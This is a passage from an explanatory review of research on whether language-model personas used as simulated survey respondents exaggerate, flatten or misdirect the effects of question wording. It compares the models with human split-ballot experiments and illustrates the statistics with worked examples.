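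In the human trial, the facts changed people's expectations more when inflation was low than when it was high. The simulation reproduced this pattern and showed it more consistently than people did. Across the treatments, the correlation between the size of the effect and the inflation rate ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 in the simulation and from 0.13 to 0.87 among people. These correlations don't measure how closely the simulated effects matched the human ones.

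Wu and colleagues think the simulated pattern is cleaner because their design has less sampling noise. The same 200 personas appear in every condition and every wave, which removes chance differences between groups. They prove that this exact balance never makes an estimated effect less precise than simple random assignment. But the model may also apply a rule about inflation more consistently than people do, and some of the extra regularity would then be an error. The correlations alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

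Hindsight could also have affected the trial, since GPT-4.1's training data includes information about inflation after 2018. Wu and colleagues instructed the model to ignore everything after the survey date, and tested the instruction by asking personas whether they knew of major events. None of the personas said they knew of the September 11 attacks when the survey date was August 2001, and all did when it was October. But 5% said in August 2008 that they knew of the bank Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, which happened that September. Wu and colleagues attribute such cases to news coverage before the event. The model could also use knowledge of later events in a persona's forecast even if the persona denied having it, and questions about awareness wouldn't detect this.

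The trial is relevant to emotional wording mainly as evidence that models can reproduce a pattern in how people react to text. It varied information and kept each treatment's wording the same across waves so that changes in wording wouldn't affect the results.

An older study, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), deals more directly with emotion. It tested how well two OpenAI models could forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the earlier model. Both models had learned from huge amounts of human text, so that training evidently isn't enough on its own to produce accurate forecasts. Forecasting a study's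 findings is also a different task from answering as one respondent after another. A model might correctly predict that people dislike "welfare" and still fail to answer as they would when given a persona prompt.

A broader replication had similarly mixed results. Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4. According to *The AI interviewer*, a study of automated interviewing that cites their work, the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted the sizes of effects. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, as when the drug wording had a greater effect on conservatives. If this result carries over to surveys, a simulation should predict whether a word shifts the public's answers more reliably than it predicts whose answers shift most.

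### What a high correlation shows

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope (as long as it rises) and wherever it crosses zero. If

$$W_{\text{model}} = a + b\,W_{\text{human}}, \qquad b > 0$$

for every effect, the correlation is exactly 1 for any values of a and b. So GPT-4 can rank effects well, and usually get their direction right, while predicting effects that are twice too large.

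The eleven wording gaps from the General Social Survey can show how much error a high correlation allows. The four models below are invented, and each correlation compares one model's gaps with the average human gaps for 1984–2004.

| What the invented model does | Correlation with human gaps | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Makes every gap 40% larger | 1.00 | The "welfare" gap is 61.2 points instead of 43.7 |
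| Adds 5 points to every gap | 1.00 | Three gaps change direction, and the gap on space grows from 0.1 to 5.1 points |
| Reproduces the two largest gaps and shows none for the other nine | 0.97 | The model misses the 10-point gap on crime and all the smaller ones |
| Reproduces the two largest gaps and reverses the other nine | 0.87 | Every gap except the two largest has the wrong sign, though some of them are close to zero |

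The last model has a higher correlation than the 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported, yet its answers shift the wrong way on most of the questions. A correlation gives the most weight to the effects furthest from the average, and "welfare" and "big cities" are far from the rest. A correlation across an archive of hundreds of effects depends less on any two of them, so GPT-4's result is much harder to get by accident, though the largest effects still count most. A researcher who wants to know whether a model reproduces ordinary wording effects would also need the slope, the share of effects in the right direction, and separate results for small and null effects.

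### Correcting the size of effects

If a model exaggerates every effect by the same factor, researchers can measure that factor on experiments with known results and divide the model's predictions by it. Halving GPT-4's predictions would correct the average overestimate that Bickley describes. Peng and colleagues propose a fuller correction, which would align the scales, restore the missing variation within subgroups and anchor the model's answers to human data.

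Rescaling doesn't remove the other errors, however. With a correlation of 0.85, even the best straight-line correction leaves errors with a standard deviation about 53% as large as that of the real effects. If the real effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, the errors would have one of about 2.6. Part of that is sampling error in the human experiments, so the model's own errors would be somewhat smaller. But the median wording gap in the General Social Survey is only 4 points, so an error of 2 or 3 points matters a great deal.

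The right factor also seems to depend on the model and the material. It would be about 2 for GPT-4 on the 70 experiments and about 6 for Qwen on the news frames that Bang and colleagues tested. In the family study, the models exaggerated the value of respect and harmony in particular, so dividing every effect by one number would overcorrect some features and undercorrect others. Researchers would need split-ballot results from people on similar wordings to find the right correction for emotional wording.

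Another option is to train the model on human answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), did this with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The training brought the model's predictions closer to people's responses, even in studies left out of its training data. This gives some support to the view that models can reproduce human wording effects, because it suggests that some of the error comes from how developers train models and that better data can reduce it. But a model can match the distribution of answers more closely and still be wrong about how a change in wording shifts them.

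Ashokkumar and colleagues propose using models to augment experiments, and acknowledge concerns about bias and misuse. They surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, and used their archives to assess several, including pilot testing, choosing between interventions and identifying findings that need replication. Choosing an intervention mostly requires ranking the options well, as does one misuse they tested, in which GPT-4 picked out social media posts likely to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine.

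Pilot testing often requires knowing the size of the wording effect as well. Suppose a model predicts that an emotional word will shift answers by 10 points from around 50%, but the true shift is 5. A researcher needs about 390 people per version of the question to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift, and about 1,570 per version to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point shift. A researcher who trusted the prediction and recruited 390 per version would have about a 29% chance of detecting the real effect, and might conclude that the word makes no difference.

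In *Social Science Moves In Silico*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis argues that even rough methods have produced promising results and that another year of work could bring substantial gains. The main results in the *Nature* paper come from GPT-4, which is now more than three years old. Its early training cutoff made it possible to test the model on studies it hadn't seen, but results from a model that old can't establish how large the error is in current models.

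## The case that models exaggerate wording effects

A model can rank human effects well and still get their size badly wrong. GPT-4 did this in the *Nature* study, where it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Bang and colleagues measured this error most clearly by rerunning an experiment with known human results on simulated respondents. Depending on the model, the simulated respondents reacted about four or six times as strongly as people.

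### One experiment on people and on personas

*Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects* (Hopkins and Mummolo, 2017) reports a December 2011 survey in which 3,318 American adults answered five questions about federal spending. About a quarter read nothing beforehand. The others first read short arguments that the researchers had written and attributed to an unnamed US senator.

Bang and colleagues reused four news frames, each a short argument about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. The terrorism argument includes a reminder of the attacks of September 11, a warning that innocent "people can be killed while traveling to visit family", and a call for more searches of suspicious passengers. The crime argument also includes a call for preventive action, against violence. The other two each include a description of a complex problem and a claim that the federal government can't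 solve it.

The arguments barely shifted people's views. On a scale from 0 to 100, each argument changed views on spending for its own issue by 1.7 points for crime, 2.2 for health care, 4.0 for terrorism and 5.5 for stimulus. The effects for crime and health care were too small to distinguish from zero. Most effects on other issues were also small. For example, the terrorism argument shifted views on crime spending by only 0.4 points.

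Bang and colleagues gave the arguments to 400 personas per group, using Qwen and Gemma. The persona prompt listed age, sex, race, education, party and ideology. For comparison, they combined the original human data with a second sample from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The average effect of an argument on its own issue was 0.10 standard deviations for people, 0.64 for Qwen and 0.45 for Gemma. In the original experiment, views on anti-terrorism spending had a standard deviation of 24 points, so on that question 0.10 standard deviations would be a shift of about 2 points and 0.64 would be about 15.

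Across the twenty combinations of argument and spending question, Qwen's effects still correlated with the human ones at 0.85. Gemma's correlated at only 0.59.

The ratio is uncertain because the human effect is so small. Judging by the standard errors in the original experiment, the human average could be off by roughly 0.05 standard deviations either way. But even if the true average were 0.15, the ratio would be about 4 for Qwen and 3 for Gemma, so sampling error in the human data can't explain the gap.

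The result comes from only two models, both mid-sized open ones with about 27 billion parameters. Bang and colleagues ran their leading closed model, GPT-6.1-Sol, only on a different survey. All four arguments were conservative, so the experiment can't show whether personas overreact as much to liberal ones.

### Personas that follow the party line

Bang and colleagues' general explanation for unrealistic personas is that the personas behave like ideologues. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected. Someone may want both stricter climate policy and lower taxes, for example. Mainly people who follow politics closely hold views that fit a single ideology, but in the simulations nearly all the personas did.

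Bang and colleagues compared simulated samples with real respondents in three American surveys. Correlations between opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong among personas as among people. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers, and personas from the same party disagreed with one another less than real party members did. When they compared two groups of real people in the same way, the ratios stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2, so chance differences between samples are unlikely to explain the results.

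The most extreme figures, 4.6 and 7.6, belong to GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models tested. The procedure may explain part of this, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions for a persona in one call, which can make a model's answers more consistent, while Qwen and Gemma answered them separately.

Other researchers report similar patterns. In the working paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had models answer 30 policy questions in place of respondents to a large 2021 election survey. The models relied heavily on each respondent's party. In one comparison, 26 of 27 models overstated how far apart Democrats and Republicans are, and the larger models tended to overstate it more. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) describes another kind of excess consistency, in which a simulated person's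 behaviour follows from their attitudes more closely than a real person's does.

It is less clear that this consistency causes the overreaction to arguments. Committed partisans should, if anything, be hard to sway. On the spending questions, Gemma's personas were more consistent than Qwen's but reacted less to the arguments. Their opinions on different issues were 2.0 times as correlated as people's, compared with 1.6 times for Qwen's. Two models are too few to settle the matter, but they don't support a simple rule that more partisan personas overreact more.

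A formula that Hopkins and Mummolo use to describe framing suggests another connection. It treats an attitude A as a weighted sum of considerations:

$$A = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

Here c is how far a consideration favours a policy, and w is the weight it gets. A frame changes the attitude by increasing one of the weights.

Suppose a person draws equally on ten considerations about anti-terrorism spending. Fear of an attack counts as +1, and the other nine average out to zero, so the attitude is 0.10. If an argument doubles the weight of fear, the attitude rises to 2/11, or 0.18. A persona that draws on only three considerations would go from 1/3 to 2/4, or from 0.33 to 0.50, which is about twice the shift. These numbers are invented, but a persona prompt with six facts does provide few other considerations to dilute an argument's effect. The same shortage of facts would give party too much influence,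 so it could produce both errors without one causing the other.

### A remedy that removes part of the error

Bang and colleagues tried to make personas less uniform by giving them stable opinions of their own. Their method has four steps.

1. They add facts to each persona at random, without using anyone's individual survey answers. The facts cover how closely the persona follows politics, how much it cares about six values such as tradition and security, and where it departs from its party. Personas who rarely follow politics depart often, and those who follow it closely don't depart at all. One persona is a strong Democrat who is "noticeably more conservative" on taxes than people with similar politics.
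2. The model reads the persona and a question, and the researchers record the probability it gives each answer.
3. They sharpen those probabilities so that the persona would usually give the same answer if asked again. Each probability p becomes proportional to p raised to the power 1/0.15. With two options, a 60% chance of "agree" becomes 94%.
4. They calibrate the answers, adjusting them until the totals match those of a human survey, either for the whole sample or within each party.

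The table gives the average effect of an argument on the issue it addresses, in human standard deviations, with the ratio to the human effect in brackets.

| Respondents | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Personas with basic facts | 0.64 (6.3) | 0.45 (4.4) |
| The same, sharpened and calibrated | 0.73 (7.2) | 0.53 (5.2) |
| Personas with added facts | 0.39 (3.8) | 0.31 (3.1) |
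| The same, sharpened and calibrated | 0.48 (4.7) | 0.38 (3.7) |

The added facts remove roughly a third of the effect, but personas still react three to five times as strongly as people. Sharpening and calibration make the overreaction worse. Bang and colleagues fitted the calibration only to personas who had read no argument and applied it unchanged to the rest, so it couldn't create an effect, but it could enlarge an existing one. Simulated answers bunch together, and spreading them out to match human answers probably also widens the gap between groups.

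Simpler fixes reduced the framing error less. Flattening the model's probabilities, which makes its answers more random, reduced Qwen's calibrated effect from 0.69 to 0.55 and left Gemma's almost unchanged. Randomness also makes answers less consistent over time. When researchers asked people the same questions ten days apart, 8.1% of the answers switched sides. For Qwen personas with the simpler fixes, 15% to 18% did, so a simulated survey repeated after ten days would show opinion changing when it hadn't. With the full method, 7.4% did.

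The added facts make personas less partisan but also make the prompt longer, so it is uncertain why they help. Bang and colleagues tested the effect of length by adding hobbies and daily routines instead. These didn't weaken the connections between a persona's opinions, so length alone doesn't explain why the original facts did. They don't report the same check for the framing experiment, where any added text might dilute an argument.

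*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues for a different cause, which is that a simulated experiment is really an observational study. In a human experiment, reading an argument doesn't change a participant's age, party or religion. A simulated respondent has only the traits given in the prompt, and the model has to fill in the rest. One of the paper's tests fixes a simulated user's age and sex, puts a leading statement before a Pew poll question, and also asks the user about party, ideology, race and other traits. If a conservative statement leads the model to assume a more Republican respondent, part of the shift in the answer comes from that change in respondent rather than from a reaction to the statement.

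That can't fully explain Bang and colleagues' result, because their prompts stated the persona's party and ideology. But an argument about terrorism could change what the model assumes about anything the prompt doesn't state, such as how much the persona fears an attack. The added facts leave less for the model to assume, which may be another reason they help.

### Contested terms without human answers

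The four arguments are very different from a single loaded word. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to one. It tested seven open-weight and three closed models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, though not every topic in every country.

One part of the study used pairs of questions that differed only in politically contested terms. In one pair, the first statement says that the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", while the second refers to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". Another part varied the premise. For example, one statement says that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another says that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from Americans. The models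 either rated their agreement on a five-point scale or wrote a short reply, which three of the ten models then scored on the same kind of scale.

Contested terms shifted the models' answers by 0.74 points on average, towards the side that uses those terms. Premises shifted them by 1.14 points. The premise figure is harder to interpret because the two statements being compared make separate claims, and a model can accept both without contradicting itself. In the rating format, the open-weight models agreed on average with both sides' statements in about a fifth of topic-country combinations. Those combinations accounted for 38% of the measured gap.

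Changing only the terms changed which side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs when rating statements, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. Open-weight models changed sides more often when they rated statements (24.0% of pairs) than when they wrote replies (9.8%), although the second figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the replies.

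The size of the shift also depended on the topic. Terms about Gaza shifted answers by 1.10 points and terms about gun control by 1.01, but terms about immigration by only 0.28. A researcher who tested only "undocumented migrants" against "illegal immigrants" would have underestimated how much the models react to wording on other topics.

These results can't show exaggeration, for two reasons. First, the models answered as themselves, not as a described person. A separate part of the study supplied biographies, but these described the user asking the question. Second, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results supply only the numerator of the effect ratio. The only people involved were members of the research team, who checked the scoring of written replies.

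Contested terms shifted the models' answers by an average of 0.74 points, or 18.5% of the distance from one end of a five-point scale to the other. This can be compared roughly with human results on other questions. The arguments in Hopkins and Mummolo's experiment shifted people's answers by 2% to 6% of their scale. The word "welfare" has one of the strongest known wording effects, shifting people's answers by at least 22% of the scale if "too much", "about right" and "too little" count as 0, 50 and 100. The average contested term therefore affected the models nearly as much as "welfare" affects people.

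That looks like overreaction, but terms such as "the Kiev regime" are unusually loaded, and people might react strongly to them too. A split ballot testing the same pairs on people would provide the missing human comparison. It is also unclear whether such terms affect answers through emotion or by signaling a political side.

### Whether inattentive people explain the gap

One defence of the models is that the effects measured in people are too small, because some people skim surveys and can't react to an argument they haven't read. A model processes every word of its prompt. On this view, simulated respondents show how people would react if they paid attention.

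There is evidence that inattentive respondents dilute framing effects in human surveys. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed an experiment in which people read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that emphasised either free speech or public safety. The survey included four attention checks disguised as ordinary questions. One asked for a favourite colour but told respondents to select both red and green. Nakamura and Imai estimated a larger framing effect among attentive people than in the whole sample.

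The same checks limit how much inattention can explain. If inattentive people don't react at all, the measured effect is the effect among attentive people multiplied by the share who are attentive:

$$W_{\text{measured}} = a \times W_{\text{attentive}}$$

Between 69% and 81% of respondents passed each attention check. If only 69% were attentive and the rest didn't react to the wording, a measured effect of 0.10 standard deviations would mean an effect of about 0.145 among attentive people. The effect would still be 4.4 times as large among Qwen's personas and 3.1 times as large among Gemma's. For inattention to explain the whole gap, the share of attentive respondents would have to be as low as about 16% for Qwen and 22% for Gemma.

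Pass rates are an imperfect measure of attention, because some people pass by luck and someone who reads a short instruction carefully may still skim an article. But even if only half the participants had taken in the arguments, Qwen's ratio would still be about 3 and Gemma's a little over 2. Inattention could explain much more of a twofold overestimate like GPT-4's.

Hopkins and Mummolo also gave participants a reason to read carefully. After each argument, they asked whether the senator was making a convincing case, partly to encourage participants to evaluate it. This probably made skimming less common than in an experiment where people only read a text.

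The small human effects may have more to do with familiarity. Hopkins and Mummolo deliberately chose prominent issues and arguments that people were likely to know. By 2011, Americans had been hearing warnings about terrorism for ten years, so one more paragraph gave them little new to react to. A persona's views come from a few lines of text and whatever the model associates with such people, and its answers may not reflect the arguments those people have already heard.

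Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that not every model overreacts. This is evidence against human inattention as the main cause of the gap. If it were the main cause, every model should overreact, because no model skips part of its prompt the way a person skims. In their human data, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and just under half of them also saw an accuracy label for each headline, supposedly from an AI system. Hoq and Weninger then gave three models the same headlines and labels, along with descriptions of the participants.

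Seeing credibility labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, after allowing for political affiliation. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 and 16.8% for Llama 3.2, a very small model (about 3 billion parameters). Hoq and Weninger had removed the randomness from the models' answers, which tends to raise these percentages, yet two of the three models reacted no more strongly than people. The experiment tested credibility labels rather than emotional wording, but it shows that a model can process every word without overreacting.

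Results from a wider range of studies are also mixed. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated effects with published human ones, leaving out human effects close to zero. It found that 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, and that overestimates were more common than underestimates. The published human effects are probably inflated, because studies that find weak or no effects are less likely to be published. If so, models exaggerate more often than this comparison suggests.

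How much human inattention justifies a model's larger wording effects depends on what the simulation is for. A researcher who wants to know how people would respond after careful reading could reasonably prefer an effect that inattention hasn't reduced. But a pollster choosing between two wordings needs to know how much answers will shift in a real sample, which includes people who skim the question.

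## The case that models flatten or misdirect wording effects

Some models barely react to a word that changes people's answers. Others shift their answers in the opposite direction, or react to things that people ignore, such as typing errors.

Models could plausibly flatten wording effects because a chat assistant's answers may not vary the way undecided people's do. If the assistant gives the same answer 50 times out of 50, there are no undecided answers for a loaded word to change.

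### "Forbid" and "allow" on nine models

The most direct evidence comes from models released in 2023. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models share five known quirks of human survey answers. One is that people are more willing to "not allow" something than to "forbid" it. To test this one, they adapted 40 pairs of yes/no questions from Pew surveys. One question in each pair asked about allowing something (or used a close synonym such as "acceptable"), and the other asked about forbidding it. Nine models answered every question 50 times, without a persona.

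The score for each pair is the share answering "no" to the first question minus the share answering "yes" to the second:

$$S = P(\text{no} \mid \text{allow}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{forbid})$$

The table shows each model's average score and how far its answers shifted when the researchers kept the first question's wording but scrambled the letters inside its words. A positive score means the model's answers moved in the same direction as people's, as in Rugg's 21-point gap. Brackets mark results that were not statistically significant.

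| Model | Average forbid/allow score | Shift from scrambled letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −60 | 10 |
| Llama 2 13B | −55 | 6 |
| Llama 2 70B | −42 | (2) |
| Llama 2 7B chat | (−7) | 25 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | (−7) | 23 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | (+4) | 16 |
| Solar | (+7) | (9) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | (+9) | (10) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +25 | 23 |

The first three rows show base models, which were trained only to predict text. The chat versions also had post-training, which turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Solar is a version of Llama 2 70B that another developer trained to follow instructions.

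Tjuatja and colleagues don't state the unit of these scores. Their formula counts answers, but a count out of 50 can't reach −60, so the scores are probably percentage points. Each of the 50 answers would then be worth 2 points, which is consistent with every average score giving an even whole number when multiplied by the 40 pairs.

The base models seem to reverse the human effect, and by a huge margin. But they may simply have preferred the first option. In the published examples, "A. Yes" always comes before "B. No". If a model answers "yes" with the same probability y to every question, its score in points is

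$$S = 100\,(1 - y) - 100\,y = 100\,(1 - 2y)$$

A model that said "yes" 80% of the time, without regard to the question, would score −60, the same as Llama 2 7B.

Two other results in the paper fit this explanation. The base models' scores were furthest from zero on the questions where their answers were most concentrated on one option (correlations with uncertainty between −0.63 and −0.74), as the formula implies for a model that favours "yes". In a separate test of acquiescence (people's tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests), the researchers compared how often models chose option A under two wordings. A constant preference for A cancels out in that comparison. The base models' scores there were much closer to zero, between −12 and +7.

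The same formula casts doubt on the one human-like result. A model that said "yes" to about 37% of all questions would score +25, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. People's answers may follow a similar pattern, since Hippler and Schwarz attribute the human effect to indifferent people who answer "no" to both questions. But a model could lean towards "no" for reasons other than indifference, and would then show the effect on questions where people don't.

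The question pairs are another problem. Tjuatja and colleagues printed seven of the 40 pairs in an earlier version of the paper, and several of the seven differ in content as well as wording. In one pair, the first question asks whether it is acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays, and the second asks whether companies should be forbidden from using it to track their employees' attendance. Another pair asks about a single national health insurance system, but only the "forbid" version describes the alternative.

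Even in the closer pairs, the two questions aren't equivalent. In one pair, the first question asks whether it is good for American universities to accept international students, and the second asks whether universities should be forbidden from accepting them. Someone who doubts that it is good may still not want a ban, and would answer "no" to both. Those answers add to a positive score, even though the person read the questions correctly and didn't react to the emotional force of "forbid".

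Wording may have affected the chat models' answers even where the score was non-significant. The reported p-value for Llama 2 70B chat implies a 95% interval from about −9 to +17 points. Wording usually shifts people's answers by less than 10 points, so that interval includes most of the effects a pollster would expect. The intervals for the two smaller chat models run from about −23 to +8 or +9, which rules out an effect as large as Rugg's but not a modest one.

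### Typos and the order of answers

The table's last column is stronger evidence that models react to the wrong things. Scrambling letters shifted Llama 2 7B chat's answers by 25 points on questions where changing "allow" to "forbid" had no significant effect. Misspelling words shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers almost as much as changing the verb did. Every model reacted significantly to at least some of the three kinds of typo the researchers tried.

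Tjuatja and colleagues assumed from earlier research that typos don't change people's answers, and did not test this on the same questions. That assumption seems safe for one wrong letter, but less safe for the heaviest scrambling, which turned "pilot drones in the following areas" into "piolt derons in the flnowolig areas". People can read that, but some might give up or answer carelessly.

Typos also provide a control for experiments on emotional wording. If a typo shifts a model's answers by 20 points, a 20-point shift after adding "terrifying" to a question doesn't show that the model reacted to the emotion. Split-ballot experiments with people rarely need this control because people ignore most small changes in a text.

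Models also react to the order of the answer options. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. All nine chose the option originally listed first more often when the researchers reversed the list and it came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often. People also favor the last option when an interviewer reads the list aloud, but they usually favor early options when they read it themselves.

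### An emotional plea after the question

Rupprecht and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of an emotional preamble. After the answer options they added: "This is very important to my research! You better do not refuse the answer." The question and options stayed the same, and each model answered 25 times with the plea and 25 times without it.

The two sets of 25 answers were identical on 82% of the questions for Llama 3.3 70B, 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 11% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. This could mean that larger models ignore the plea and small ones react strongly to it.

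The figures don't support that conclusion, because a model that answers at random will rarely give two identical sets even if nothing changes. Suppose a model chooses between two options with equal probability. The chance that two sets of 25 answers contain the same number of each is

$$\frac{\binom{50}{25}}{2^{50}} \approx 0.11$$

Llama 3.2 1B has the same figure, so the plea may not have affected it. Rupprecht and colleagues did find that smaller models answered the same prompt less consistently.

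At the other extreme, a model that chose one option 99% of the time would produce identical sets for only about 64% of questions. To reach 82%, Llama 3.3 70B must have given the same answer every time on most questions. The result therefore reflects how fixed its answers were more than how it reacts to emotion.

The plea was also aimed at refusals, not opinions. With it, some larger models refused slightly less often, while two Chinese models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 6B, refused more often. No people answered the questions with the plea, so there is no human effect to compare with.

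Neither Rupprecht and colleagues nor Tjuatja and colleagues gave the models personas, so they tested assistants rather than simulated respondents. This may not matter much. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two chat models' answers with and without personas, using more than 70,000 answers from American participants in the World Values Survey. Personas barely changed the results on most questions, though they caused large errors on a few. But the study measured agreement with real answers rather than wording effects, so a persona could still change how a model reacts to a word.

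### Answers with little room to move

Fixed answers can hide a wording effect. Suppose an emotional word makes "agree" more likely by multiplying its odds by a constant. If the probability starts at 50% and rises to 62%, the odds have gone up by a factor of 1.63. Starting from 98%, the same factor raises the probability to only 98.8%. For small changes,

$$\Delta p \approx \beta\, p\,(1 - p)$$

where β is the push the word gives to the log of the odds. The shift is about 13 times as large at 50% as at 98%.

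A simulation with average agreement near 50% may still respond very little to wording. If half the personas have a 98% probability of agreeing and the other half have a 2% probability, the average is 50%, but the word in this example would raise it by only about 1 point. Simulated partisans could easily produce this pattern because party explains so much of their answers. Researchers should therefore check the probabilities for individual personas as well as the overall average.

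In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) found a severe case of this problem while testing whether the order of two yes/no questions affects the answers of Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The model's probabilities were close to 0% or 100% on 17 of 18 question pairs, and on 7 of 8 when it was given a survey-respondent persona. Changing which label stood for "yes" also altered some of the results. Kang recommends checking that a model's probabilities vary enough before interpreting them as a distribution of survey answers.

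James Bisbee and colleagues had found similarly narrow simulated answers earlier, in a 2024 study that used scales with more options. They had ChatGPT answer as different people and rate social and political groups on feeling thermometers, the 0-to-100 scales of warmth used in American election surveys. The average ratings were close to real ones, but individual ratings varied less than people's.

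The pattern persists in 2026 models. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six models profiles of 93,901 real people from 66 countries and asked how satisfied each person was with life, from 1 to 10. Within income groups, the standard deviation of people's answers averaged 2.17. For the models' answers, it ranged from 0.86 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 1.64 (Gemini 3.8 Flash), which is 24% to 60% lower.

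Part of this comes from the task. Powdthavee instructed the models to answer "as that person would most likely answer it" and collected one answer per profile. The variation in real answers has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[V \mid B]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(V \mid B)\big]$$

The first part is the variation between people with different profiles (B, as before), and the second is the variation among people with the same profile. A best guess for each profile leaves out the second part. If profiles explained 30% of the variance in life satisfaction, even perfect best guesses would have a standard deviation 45% smaller than people's. Ordinary regression models also understated the spread when Powdthavee used them to predict the same answers.

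Asking for a best guess can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to answer as 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area, giving it each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 earlier questions. They registered its predictions for 22 new questions before the survey began, so the model couldn't have seen the results. With all scales converted to 0–1, the simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people's answers. A low temperature setting may account for some of the gap.

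GPT-4.1 was also poor at identifying the questions on which people disagreed most. Its ranking of the 22 questions by variance correlated at 0.31 with the human ranking, compared with 0.92 between rankings from two random halves of the human sample. Training the model on an earlier wave of the survey raised the correlation with the human ranking to 0.44. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model to find questions that are sensitive to wording, since people are likely to disagree on those questions.

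Models can show large effects even when their answers vary little. In Powdthavee's data, people's average life satisfaction rose by 0.22 points with each step up a ten-step income scale, and the models' rose by 0.24 to 0.28. The models slightly exaggerated the differences between income groups, although their answers varied far less than people's within each group. *Beyond Averages* (2026) similarly found that models reproduced patterns across experimental conditions reasonably well but not the distribution of answers. It also found that prompts asking for a direct answer preserved more variety than prompts asking the model to reason first.

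A narrow spread of views could produce both exaggeration and flattening. In a hypothetical survey, people's views on a policy follow a bell curve, everyone above a cut-off says "agree", and an emotional word raises every view by 0.3 human standard deviations. The personas have the same average view as the people but only 40% of the spread, about what GPT-5.6 Luna showed.

| Average view before the emotional word | People who agree | Personas who agree | Effect ratio |
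|---|---|---|---|
| At the cut-off | 50% → 62% | 50% → 77% | 2.3 |
| One human standard deviation above the cut-off | 84% → 90% | 99.4% → 99.9% | 0.1 |

The word affects people and personas equally in this example. On the evenly divided question, many personas are close enough to the cut-off to cross it together, while on the lopsided question almost all already agree. If real models behave like this, researchers studying divisive questions would find that models exaggerate wording effects, and researchers studying questions with a popular answer would find that models don't react to wording. Researchers could test this by comparing the same model's effect ratios on the two kinds of question.

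### Post-training and socially desirable answers

Post-training is a plausible cause of fixed answers, because developers use it to make assistants consistent and inoffensive. Tjuatja and colleagues compared the three Llama 2 base models with their chat versions and concluded that training on human preferences made models less sensitive to question changes that affect people's answers and more sensitive to typos. Where typos had significant effects on both versions of a model, the effect was larger for the chat version in 21 of 27 cases, and 68% larger on average.

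The result for typos is clear, at least for this family of models. The base models didn't have a human-like reaction to "forbid" and "allow", so that result is not evidence that post-training removes one. The base models' scores were strongly negative, probably because of a preference for "A. Yes", and post-training mostly removed that. On another of the five tests, which added or removed a middle option, the chat models reacted more strongly in the human direction than the base models did.

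Post-training can also stop a model from answering. Tjuatja and colleagues tried to include GPT-4, but it gave a valid answer only about 21 times out of 50, and none on nearly a quarter of the questions. Its replies often began with phrases such as "As a language model". A researcher who keeps only the valid answers may lose the most sensitive questions, where emotional wording is of most interest.

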